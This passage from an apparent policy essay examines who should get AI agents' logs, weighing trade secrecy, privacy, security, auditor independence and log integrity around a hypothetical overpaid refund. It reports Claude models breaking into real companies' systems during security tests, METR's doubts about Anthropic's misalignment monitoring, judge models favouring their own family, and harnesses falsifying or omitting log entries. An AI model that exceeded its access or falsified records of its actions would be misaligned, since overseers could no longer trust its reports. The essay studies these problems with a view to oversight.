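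In *Monsanto*, the Court held that disclosing data the government had promised to keep secret could be a taking of property that requires compensation. It found no taking where companies had submitted data after the law warned them that the government might disclose it. This is a reason for Congress to write a statute that gives notice and applies to new contracts. Notice may not always be enough, though. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. Giving a customer a trace in confidence exposes the vendor to much less risk than publishing it would.

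Information is harder to keep confidential when many customers receive it. If a vendor has 6,000 customers, any of them could leak its design. The vendor could sue the customer responsible, but that would not make the information secret again.

The vendor and the deployer may also disagree about whether a field is secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the credit-score case discussed earlier, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company relying on trade secrecy to refuse an explanation must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. A telemetry statute could use the same procedure. It would work much better if the regulator ruled on types of field, since no regulator could examine every trace.

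### Whose information is in the refund trace

| Part of the trace | Whose information it is | Vendor's claim to secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's complaint | The customer's personal data, which the retailer is responsible for | None |
| Refund policy, with the €200 limit | The retailer's | None |
| Order 5117, €840 and the payment result | The retailer's, and personal data about the customer | None |
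| Name of any manager who approved the payment | The retailer's, and personal data about an employee | None |
| Search query | The vendor's software wrote it to find the retailer's policy | Weak |
| Hand-off to the payments agent | The retailer's order data, in a message the vendor's software wrote | Moderate, because many hand-offs together show how the vendor organises the work |
| Names and versions of the models | The vendor's | Moderate, because they reveal its suppliers |
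| Vendor's standing instructions | The vendor's | Strong |
| Model's reasoning | The vendor's or its model supplier's, though it may repeat data about the order | Strong |

Much of the information in the trace came from the retailer. The retailer's refund policy does not become the vendor's secret when the vendor copies it into a prompt beside its own instructions. The vendor does have to separate the two before releasing the prompt, which is easy if its software stores them separately but tedious if they are in one block of text.

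The hand-off is the hardest field to classify, and it is also the one that reveals the fault. A competitor would learn almost nothing from the message "Refund order 5117, damaged on arrival, order total €840", but ten thousand such messages, from orders of every kind, would reveal a good deal about what the vendor's agents pass to one another. The vendor could remove its fixed wording and release only the facts in each message, and the retailer would still see that the limit was missing.

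These categories don't help a vendor that fears someone will train on the agent's actions. Each tool call contains the retailer's data, but Kopiczko and colleagues' student model learned from the sequence of calls. To prevent such training completely, a vendor would have to withhold the retailer's own transactions, which is very hard to defend.

### Customers' data

People tell customer-service agents about illnesses, divorces and money troubles. Under the specimen rule, the vendor, the retailer and the monitor could each end up with a copy of that text.

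The GDPR requires data minimisation, so an organisation may handle only the personal data it needs for its purpose. A law that made vendors keep logs would give them a legal basis for keeping personal data, but lawmakers would still have to justify each field in the logs. The specimen rule fits this principle poorly because it requires every message to and from users to be kept for six months.

A monitor looking for excessive refunds needs the order number, the amount, the limit and any approval, but not the complaint or the customer's name. The retailer could send the monitor those four fields for every refund and release the text of a run only when the fields triggered an alarm. This would have caught the €840 refund, but it would miss problems that show up only in the text, such as an agent being rude to customers or giving them false information.

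People who have nothing to do with the agent's mistakes also demand stored conversations. In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A retailer that keeps six months of complaints could face a similar demand in a dispute with a sofa manufacturer.

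### Monitoring employees

When an employee gives an agent instructions, the telemetry also records the employee's work. An office agent's transcript shows what the employee asked for and when, how often they had to correct the result, and what they didn't know how to do. Even in the refund case, a year of approvals would show how many refunds each manager allowed and how long each decision took.

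European employers have some freedom to monitor staff, but they need to give notice and a good reason. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages on his work messaging account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because its courts had not established whether the employer had told him in advance how extensive the monitoring would be. American employers face fewer limits, though New York State requires them to notify new employees of electronic monitoring.

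In Germany, a works council elected by employees can block a monitoring system until it reaches an agreement with the employer or an arbitration panel decides. The rule covers technical equipment intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and the courts apply it to any equipment capable of doing so.

A Hamburg labour court applied this rule to AI in January 2024, when a works council tried to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court refused, partly because the employer had no access to the records OpenAI kept. A legal right to telemetry could undermine that reasoning, because the employer would be able to get the records. German works councils would then probably have a say over many more agents.

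Giving employees a say might lead to a better system. A works council, for instance, could accept a feed that replaces employees' names with codes and reveals a name only after an incident. Employees may also want records, because if an agent assigns their shifts or rates their performance, the trace could show that it used the wrong data. The privacy objection therefore supports limits on what an employer can see and use, but it gives much weaker support to a rule that lets only the vendor see the data.

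### Log stores as targets

A store of traces is attractive to thieves because it gathers information that a business otherwise keeps in many places. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anybody on the internet could open. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported it.

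Someone who stole the furniture retailer's traces would learn the names of its tools and what each can do. They would also learn that the payments agent never receives the refund policy, and could exploit this until the vendor fixed it. Tool calls sometimes contain passwords or access tokens, which could let the thief into other systems.

Third-party monitors add another risk because one firm may have access to many deployers. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chat product that hundreds of companies had connected to their customer records. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other services. A monitor that watched agents for 700 retailers would need better security than any of those retailers. The specimen rule lets a vendor object to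 a monitor with a specific security failing.

Vendors already keep such stores for their own purposes. Anthropic requires customers of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 to accept 30 days of data retention unless it expressly authorises an exception. If vendors kept records for six months, they would hold about six times as much data at any moment. A vendor could instead shrink its central store by sending each record to the deployer and deleting its own copy within days. But this would move the risk to deployers, and a small shop may protect its files less well than its vendor does.

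### Access for auditors and regulators only

A vendor could accept outside checks but insist that only a few trusted people carry them out. Then no customer would receive the vendor's design, and fewer copies of customers' data would exist. Sun and colleagues propose such a system. It would secure the vendor's logs and give customers a verified result without showing them the internal steps. A trusted auditor might get partial access, for example to encrypted usage records.

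Such an auditor needs enough access to find the fault. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) compares auditors who can examine a system's internal workings with those who can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The latter can't study the system's components separately. They may miss failures or misread their causes, and they learn little that would help anyone fix them. An auditor who sent the refund agent a thousand invented complaints might notice some excessive payments but, unlike a retailer with the trace, could not link them to the hand-off.

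Casper and colleagues want auditors to have much more access, including to the model's internal parameters and the developer's documentation, code and test results. To protect secrets, they suggest that auditors run analyses through a controlled interface or work at a secure site, under legal duties like those of financial auditors. Few people would give a deployer such as a furniture shop access to a model's parameters, so auditors could run checks that deployers could not, even with a right to telemetry.

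*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) makes the case for evaluation by outsiders who are not formal auditors. It recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, and a way to send each report to every company the flaw may affect. If the retailer reported its overpaid refund this way, other companies using the same vendor could check their own payments. But the retailer would first have to discover the problem, and its report would be far more useful with the trace attached.

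Existing schemes give outside checkers quite different roles. The EU's AI Act lets independent certification bodies inspect a high-risk system's documentation and data, and in some circumstances the model itself. For most sensitive uses, however, including hiring, the 2024 Act lets vendors assess their own systems, so no outside assessor need ever inspect the agent that screens forklift drivers. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and, on a regulator's request, to give approved researchers access to data for studying certain risks.

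A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed letting the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, but it did not pass that year. The auditors in the White House accord check AI companies' controls, not individual customers' agents. AIUC-1, a private standard for agents that an insurance start-up launched in 2025, is closer to the retailer's concerns and requires new technical tests at least every quarter.

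Quarterly tests are frequent for an audit but too infrequent for supervising refunds. Suppose that one run in 2,000 loses the refund limit at the vendor from the storage example, which has 10,000 runs a day. Over 91 days, that makes 455 bad refunds among 910,000 runs. An auditor who examined 500 random runs at the end of the quarter would have about a 22% chance of seeing even one of them. A larger sample would help, and an auditor who knew to search for payments above a limit would do much better, but either would find the bad refunds only after the money had been paid out.

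An auditor could instead run software that checks every run as it happens. This would solve the sampling problem but require a live feed of every customer's transactions, and the data the auditor stored would become a very attractive target for attackers. The auditor would still need information that only each deployer can supply, such as a temporary increase in the refund limit or a manager's promise to a customer over the phone.

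## Whether vendors can be relied on to sell oversight of their own agents

An outside auditor would need a live feed of every refund, which the vendor already has. The vendor could monitor its own agents and sell the retailer a warning service without sharing its secrets or customers' complaints with anyone new. This would also be the easiest kind of oversight for a shop with no engineers to buy.

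But the vendor would have a conflict of interest. It earns money by charging customers to see what its agent did, and it may lose customers or face claims if it reports that the agent failed. It might charge more for the records than some customers will pay, or keep quiet about a fault it knows of. It might also sincerely overrate its own product. Each of these problems needs its own evidence, because a vendor can have one without the others.

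### A log that only some customers could read

The best-documented case about pricing is a breach of Microsoft email. In May and June 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel of officials and private experts, links the hackers to China. The hackers had obtained a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016, and a flaw in Microsoft's software let them use it to forge credentials for almost any mailbox on its business email service. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

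The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. State's security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alarm when an unfamiliar program opened a mailbox. The rule used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. State had bought that licence, but few if any of the other victims had. State contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Over the next ten days Microsoft confirmed the intrusion, and its investigation identified the other 21 organisations.

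The licence also limited what victims could learn afterwards. When the Commerce Department asked what the hackers had done in its mailboxes, Microsoft switched on the fuller log, but it recorded only activity from then on. Microsoft had not collected the earlier records because Commerce had not paid for them. Microsoft shared parts of the logs it kept for tracking attackers, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found that Commerce still could not fully assess the damage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had similar trouble checking what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, because the British victims lacked the fuller log too.

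It is less clear that a free log would have led more victims to discover the intrusion. CISA recreated part of the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. But the Board heard that few organisations studied this log in detail, and that smaller ones would find it difficult to do so. Even State's alarms looked like they might be normal activity, and the rule that triggered them had given false alarms before. The case therefore supports free records much more strongly for investigating incidents than for detecting them.

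The Board said that charging extra for detailed security logs "should stop". It recommended a minimum standard under which cloud companies would log all access to a customer's business data, including their own access, provide the logs to the customer at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months. But it accepted that many customers would still have to buy tools or expertise to analyse the logs.

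Microsoft changed its policy before the Board reported. In July 2023, eight days after it made the intrusion public, it announced that customers on its standard plan would get the mailbox log and more than 30 other types of record at no extra charge. It also doubled the standard retention period to 180 days. Federal agencies received the fuller logs by February 2024. The speed of the announcement suggests that cost was not the main obstacle. Microsoft did this without a new law, but only after hackers read the Commerce Secretary's email and US officials criticised its charges. A furniture shop that lost €840 would not put a vendor under similar pressure.

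Agent vendors now divide their customers in a similar way. Anthropic, for example, reserves Cowork transcripts for its Enterprise plan. Charging for searching records or watching them around the clock seems reasonable, because that work costs money. Never collecting the basic record for customers on a cheaper plan is harder to justify, since they can't buy it after something goes wrong.

Microsoft's charge for logging other companies' AI applications also raises the worry that a company selling both agents and the system for supervising them could make a rival's agents more expensive to supervise than its own. There is no evidence that Microsoft set its prices for this purpose, but a customer comparing two agents would have to add the cost of monitoring to the price of each.

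### Faults that customers did not hear about

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security firm Pistachio was testing a product that reads the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The log is supposed to show when Copilot reads a file for an employee, but Korman noticed that it sometimes didn't. An employee planning to join a competitor could have used this gap to read files unnoticed. Korman found the gap so easy to reproduce that it had probably also occurred by accident at many companies.

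Korman describes what followed in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Korman reported the gap straight away. Microsoft rated it "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. On a call on 14 August, it told Korman it had no plans to inform customers.

Microsoft gave two reasons for not issuing a CVE, the public identifier that lets companies look up a security flaw. It first said that it issues CVEs when customers have to act to stay protected, and that this fix would reach them automatically. Korman replied that Microsoft's published policy was different. Microsoft then said that it issues CVEs for flaws of this kind when they are rated "critical", and that this one was not. Korman accepts that this second reason matches the policy but thinks the policy is wrong.

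These reasons come from Korman's side of the correspondence, and Pistachio sells security products. The gap itself has some independent support. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, by Office 365 IT Pros, a group that writes technical guides to Microsoft's products, describes it a little more narrowly, as a record that lacked the file's name. A test after the fix found the file details in the record.

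Microsoft's first reason makes sense for most flaws in online services, because customers have nothing to do if the company fixes a flaw before anybody exploits it. But fixing a flaw in logging does not restore the missing entries. A hospital that relied on the log to show who had opened a patient's file would need to know that the entries before 18 August might be incomplete. It could then look for other evidence, or at least stop treating the log as proof that nobody had opened the file. Korman reports that another researcher had told Microsoft about the problem a year earlier, so the gap may have lasted a long time. More than a year before Korman's report, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies publish all their vulnerabilities, including those that customers need not fix themselves.

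The Board had already criticised Microsoft for leaving an error uncorrected. In September 2023, Microsoft published a post saying Storm-0558 had most probably found the stolen key in a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory taken when it crashes. Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft called the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause would misjudge their own risk.

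Vendors sometimes report their own faults in detail. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three security tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then reported that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic also volunteered that one of its classifiers had an eleven-month gap that the company had not previously noticed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's own document.

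Anthropic's candour is good evidence that a conflict of interest does not always keep a vendor silent. However, it found the missed transcripts while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies' models and safeguards. Without METR's request, the fourth break-in might have stayed hidden for longer, even from Anthropic. The break-ins had outside victims, whom Anthropic notified, so it could not have expected to keep them entirely private. By contrast, if an agent overpays a refund, the vendor may be the only party that knows why.

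Nobody can say how often vendors keep quiet, because most of the known cases were noticed by an outsider. The specimen rule above would not have solved the Copilot problem by itself, because it gives deployers records but does not require vendors to tell them when the records turn out to be faulty. A duty to notify every affected customer of a known gap and its dates would be a small burden on vendors and would reveal little about their designs.

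### Outside reviews of Anthropic's judgement

Someone independent has to look at the same evidence to detect bias in a vendor's judgement. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which is the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. That conclusion rests partly on how well Anthropic monitors the agents it uses internally. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

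Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view that October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who read only the published report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was.

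METR has made related criticisms in other reviews. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) suggested that Anthropic might be overconfident about the reliability of its monitoring. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered a February 2026 report, found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the risk had been low in July, but METR thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

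In all four reviews, METR was less confident than Anthropic in some part of Anthropic's case. This may be because companies judge their own safeguards generously. But any critical reviewer looks for weak points, and METR could be too pessimistic. The reviews cover a single company that chose to invite criticism, and they concern catastrophic risks, not mistaken refunds. They still bear on the retailer's decision, because the retailer would be relying on its vendor to make the same kind of judgement about whether the monitoring works well enough to catch what matters.

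The vendor also controlled much of what METR could see or publish. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report. The terms have since improved. According to Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff were getting almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their published risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, though METR could at least disclose the redactions.

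### Models that grade their own family

Nobody can read millions of agent runs, so companies increasingly have a language model read them. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. A vendor will usually prefer its own model for this work because it is convenient and cheap. If that model judges text like its own leniently, it could miss faults without anybody intending it.

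Researchers have studied this tendency by asking models to grade answers, including their own. A model that gives its own answers the highest scores may have written the best answers, so researchers have to separate bias from quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures bias as the model's score for its own answer minus a "gold" score, which stands in for the answer's true quality. If a model gives its own answer 8 out of 10 and the gold score is 7, the bias is 1, regardless of how other models' answers scored.

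Models vary widely in how much they favour their own outputs. *Play Favorites* (2025), which adjusted statistically for quality, found that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Meta's small Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The bias was large enough to decide a close contest between two leading models, but not to make a bad answer look good. *UDA* (2025) compared each judge's ratings of its own answers with other judges' ratings and found a much wider spread. On one set of questions, judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did.

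A vendor's monitor and agent may be different versions, so a judge's bias toward other models in its family is more relevant here than bias toward its own work. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested how large models judged the work of smaller models from the same family. Google's Gemma preferred the smaller Gemma model 3.80% more often than the other judges did, and Llama preferred the smaller Llama model 2.63% more often. Alibaba's Qwen preferred the smaller Qwen model 2.78% less often. *Play Favorites* found no family bias in Llama or Mistral models.

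A deployer would therefore need test results for the particular judge and agent to tell whether a vendor's model will be lenient. Using a judge from another company might not remove the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them, even when another company made those models.

These experiments are fairly weak evidence about monitoring, because the judges were grading the quality of writing and answers. Spotting an agent's unauthorized payments is a different task, and a model that grades style leniently might still be strict about them. Many of the 2025 results also come from models that are now badly out of date.

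The €840 refund can be checked without a model's judgment, because a simple check of amounts and approvals works the same way for every vendor's agent. The bias matters more for questions that need interpretation, such as whether the agent misled a customer or ignored part of a complaint. For those, the retailer could have its own staff review a sample of conversations and see how often they disagree with the vendor's monitor, but it would need access to the conversations.

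### Who is buying the monitoring firms

A deployer that doesn't trust its vendor can hire an independent firm, but some of those firms now belong to companies that sell AI or the computing it runs on.

| Buyer | Firm | What the firm offered | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, a cloud data company | TruEra | Testing and monitoring of AI applications | May 2024 |
| CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies | Weights & Biases | Tracking of model training and monitoring of AI applications | May 2025 |
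| Anthropic (hired the team) | Humanloop | Testing and monitoring of applications built on language models | August 2025 |
| OpenAI | Neptune | Tracking of model training | December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | Security testing of AI applications and agents | March 2026 |
| Google | Wiz | Security monitoring of cloud systems | March 2026 |

Customers sometimes lose the product. Humanloop shut down its service within weeks of the announcement, and Neptune closed its service to outside customers a few months after OpenAI agreed to buy it. By contrast, OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's tools into Frontier, its platform for companies' agents, and keep the open-source version going. Anyone can inspect and run open-source tests without OpenAI's help, which limits how far a new owner could weaken them unnoticed.

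Google's purchase of Wiz shows how a change of owner could put independent scrutiny at risk. After the Storm-0558 intrusion, Wiz independently examined the stolen key and concluded that it could have opened many more kinds of application than Microsoft had first reported. Wiz can still investigate Microsoft now that Google owns it, and may be more eager to, but its customers have more reason to wonder whether it would publish a similar finding about Google.

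No public evidence shows that any of these firms has hidden a fault in its new owner's products. The purchases may well have made the owners' products safer, since the testers now work alongside the engineers. Deployers also have other suppliers. Datadog and Fiddler sell monitoring but are not major suppliers of models. Large security companies have also bought testing firms, including Protect AI, which Palo Alto Networks acquired in 2025, and Lakera, which Check Point acquired the same year. But if a retailer chose a monitoring company for its independence, the vendor of the retailer's agent might buy that company a year later. A contract could let the retailer leave without penalty if that happened.

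### Auditors and consultants after Enron

Financial auditing had a similar conflict of interest. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after using outside partnerships to hide debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it, including consulting. Critics argued that an auditor with so much other business at stake would hesitate to challenge its client.

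Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars a firm that audits a listed company from selling it certain other services, such as bookkeeping, financial system design and internal audit. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires the auditor and must approve any other work it does. The partner in charge of the audit must change every five years, and a new public body inspects the audit firms.

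The ban on designing financial systems is the closest parallel to agents, because it stops a firm from checking figures that its own system produced. A vendor that monitors its own agent is likewise checking the output of its own system. In one respect the vendor is even less independent than Andersen, which was a separate company from Enron. Companies should still check their own work, and Sarbanes-Oxley did not abolish internal audit. A comparable rule for agents would let vendors sell monitoring but would not count it as an independent check where a law or contract required one. The deployer could appoint another monitor, which would receive the same records.

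Studies disagree on whether consulting fees corrupted audits. In 2002, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies that paid their auditors more for other services showed more signs of manipulating their earnings. The same year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no link between such fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might fail. Auditors have reputations to protect as well as fees to earn, and AI vendors could say the same of themselves.

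An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence that these arrangements matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly selected some factories for a different system, which assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. The rechecks may have mattered as much, and a monitor of agents can recheck a vendor's findings only if it has the underlying records.

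A monitor that is commercially separate from a vendor can still have other ties to it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would struggle to meet the independence rules for accountants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR's published criticisms suggest that its ties have not silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer without a legal right of access, which a monitor could not lose by annoying the vendor.

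### What only the vendor can see

Vendors can reasonably reply that they built the system and can see what is happening to thousands of customers at once. An attack that looks like one odd event to a single customer may be part of an obvious pattern to the vendor. Anthropic could link the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in its distillation complaint only because it could compare accounts across its whole service.

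The Storm-0558 case supports both this reply and the criticism of Microsoft's prices. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. After Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, any further attempt to use it had to come from the hackers, which helped the company trace their activity across its systems. The FBI told the Board that Microsoft's help had been critically important in identifying the targets and understanding how the hackers got in. Even with perfect logs, most of the 22 organisations might never have known they had been hacked if Microsoft had done nothing.

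But Microsoft began looking only because State had called. State's staff had spent three years learning how outsiders misuse mailboxes, and they knew which programs normally opened State's own. Microsoft knew much more about its own software, yet it missed the theft of the key and later lacked the logs to determine how or when the hackers had taken it. A vendor with wide access and expert knowledge may still fail to record the right things about itself.

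The refund case would probably divide up the same way. The retailer knows that €840 is too much for a torn seam and may be the first to notice. The vendor can then search every customer's runs for hand-offs that dropped a limit, which the retailer cannot do. For a retailer that would not read its logs anyway, buying the vendor's monitoring is likely to be better than having records and no monitor. But if it reports the €840 refund and the vendor replies that the agent worked correctly, a retailer with only the vendor's alerts has no way to check that claim.

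## Whether a vendor's logs are independent evidence

Suppose the retailer disputes the €840 refund, and two days later the vendor sends the full trace instead of just alerts. The vendor's harness wrote every line of that trace, and the vendor's servers stored it until then. The retailer can now read the vendor's account of the refund, but it can't yet check it against a record the vendor didn't write.

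How much this matters depends on what the trace shows. If the hand-off lacks the €200 limit, the retailer can probably rely on the trace, because a vendor has little reason to invent a fault in its own software. If the hand-off includes the limit, or the trace shows a manager's approval, the trace helps the vendor, and the retailer has good reason to want a second source. American evidence law makes a similar distinction. A party can generally use its opponent's statements against the opponent, but its own out-of-court statements in its favour are usually hearsay. Courts often admit computer logs anyway, for instance as routine business records, so the retailer might have to argue that the vendor's trace is untrustworthy.

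A log can also be wrong without anyone being dishonest. Microsoft treated the gap in its Copilot audit log as a flaw to fix, and AgentTrace's design lets a payment go through even if logging fails.

### Integrity and completeness

A log can have integrity without being complete, and vice versa. It has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the software wrote them, and it is complete if it contains everything that happened within its intended scope.

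The usual way to protect integrity is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, changing one character produces a quite different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The seven rows of the refund trace would form a chain like this:

1. The harness writes row 1 and computes a fingerprint, F1, from its text.
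2. It writes row 2 and computes F2 from the text of row 2 combined with F1.
3. It does the same for each later row, so F7 depends on the text of all seven.
4. When the run ends, the vendor sends F7 to the retailer.
5. A week later, somebody changes the hand-off message in row 5. This changes F5, and therefore F6 and F7.
6. The retailer recomputes the chain from the trace it receives. The result doesn't match the F7 it has kept, so it knows that something changed.

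Suppose the logging software failed at 14:02:18 and never wrote row 7, the payment. The chain would end at F6, the vendor would send F6, and the trace would match it. Numbering the rows would not reveal the gap, because the harness numbers only the rows it writes.

The chain also works only if the retailer has its own copy of the last fingerprint. Without one, whoever changed row 5 could recompute F5, F6 and F7, and the new chain would look as sound as the old one. A digital signature has the same weakness if the vendor holds the signing key, because the vendor can change the log and sign it again.

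The specimen rule above gives the vendor two working days to produce a full trace, by which time the vendor knows there is a dispute. The rule could also require the vendor to send the retailer a fingerprint of the trace at the end of every run, so that the vendor could not alter the trace during those two days without the retailer noticing. A typical fingerprint is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the vendor's instructions.

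*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a more elaborate system for companies that can't agree on who should hold the fingerprints. It groups an agent's actions into batches and publishes one fingerprint per batch on a public blockchain. In tests it detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry, at a publishing cost of $2.30 per 100,000 actions. It also lets a company release three actions out of a thousand and prove that they belong to the original record, which would partly answer the secrecy objection. But the system protects only the actions that reach the recorder. It can't guarantee that all of them do, and the paper calls completeness an "explicit non-goal".

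Few agents have even this much protection. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the integrity of logs in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed kept tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

### "Hearsay" and the second record

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) tested whether someone who was not present for an agent's run can check the harness's record of it. It first examined sixteen agent frameworks with public source code. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept only a log the framework wrote about its own activity. The survey excluded closed products, so it is only indirect evidence about commercial hosted agents.

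The adversary in the experiments is the harness. It may omit, invent or change entries in its record, during the run or afterwards. Dai and colleagues assume that the harness can't write to the outside record, which they call the ledger, and can reach the model only through a program that logs the traffic. They also assume that whoever runs the test environment is honest.

A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so the ledger contains every request to the model, every reply, every program that ran and every file that changed. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record. An entry found only in the ledger was omitted from the record, and an entry found only in the record was invented or altered.

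In the simplest test, aider, a coding harness, kept a hash chain over its own log while producing 28 false records, 14 with an omission and 14 with a fabrication. The hash chain flagged none of them because nobody had changed the entries after aider wrote them, while the comparison with the ledger flagged all 28.

The researchers knew in advance what was false in that test, so they also tried the comparison as an auditor would use it, on one unfamiliar record at a time. They set the rules beforehand and collected 84 runs driven by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. In the 84 untouched records, it never falsely reported an invented or altered entry, and every omission it reported was real. In an earlier set, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 untouched originals, mostly because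 of one harmless kind of mismatch. A monitor would probably have to tune its rules for each new log format before relying on them.

People and models read 115 records that each had one careful alteration, along with the untouched originals. They did much worse when they had only the harness's record.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Untouched records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
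| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by treating two in five of the genuine records as untrustworthy. Given a record, the models correctly named the fault the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs, but each overestimated the share of its quotations that rested on something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Newer models may be better at spotting a false entry, though an omission is harder to spot because it can leave a record that looks normal.

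The ledger also exposed an unplanned gap in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or a similar reason on 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Of 365 untouched harness records, only 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A retailer therefore has no reason to presume that its vendor's log is false, but may be unable to tell from the log itself whether it is one of the misleading ones.

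The study covered only five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, which are very different from customer service. A model that knew the rules got 35 of 100 invented entries past the ledger's original check, though a one-line repair after the first round caught all 50 attempts in the second. When a harness misled the model as well as the reader, the log of model traffic contained the same falsehood, and only the log of programs exposed it.

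The assumption that the operator is honest is the hardest to apply to the refund. The vendor runs the environment in which its agent works, so a ledger kept by the vendor would be one more vendor log. Dai and colleagues did check the ledger against copies that the operator could not alter. They retrieved the model supplier's own records of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger exactly.

This could help the retailer a lot if its vendor buys models from another company. The supplier's copy of the 14:02:15 call would contain the hand-off message as the payments agent received it, which would show whether the message included the €200 limit. But the supplier would normally release that copy only to its own customer, the vendor, and may not keep it for long. If the vendor makes its own models, there is no outside copy.

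### Why the vendor's log can't prove that nothing is missing

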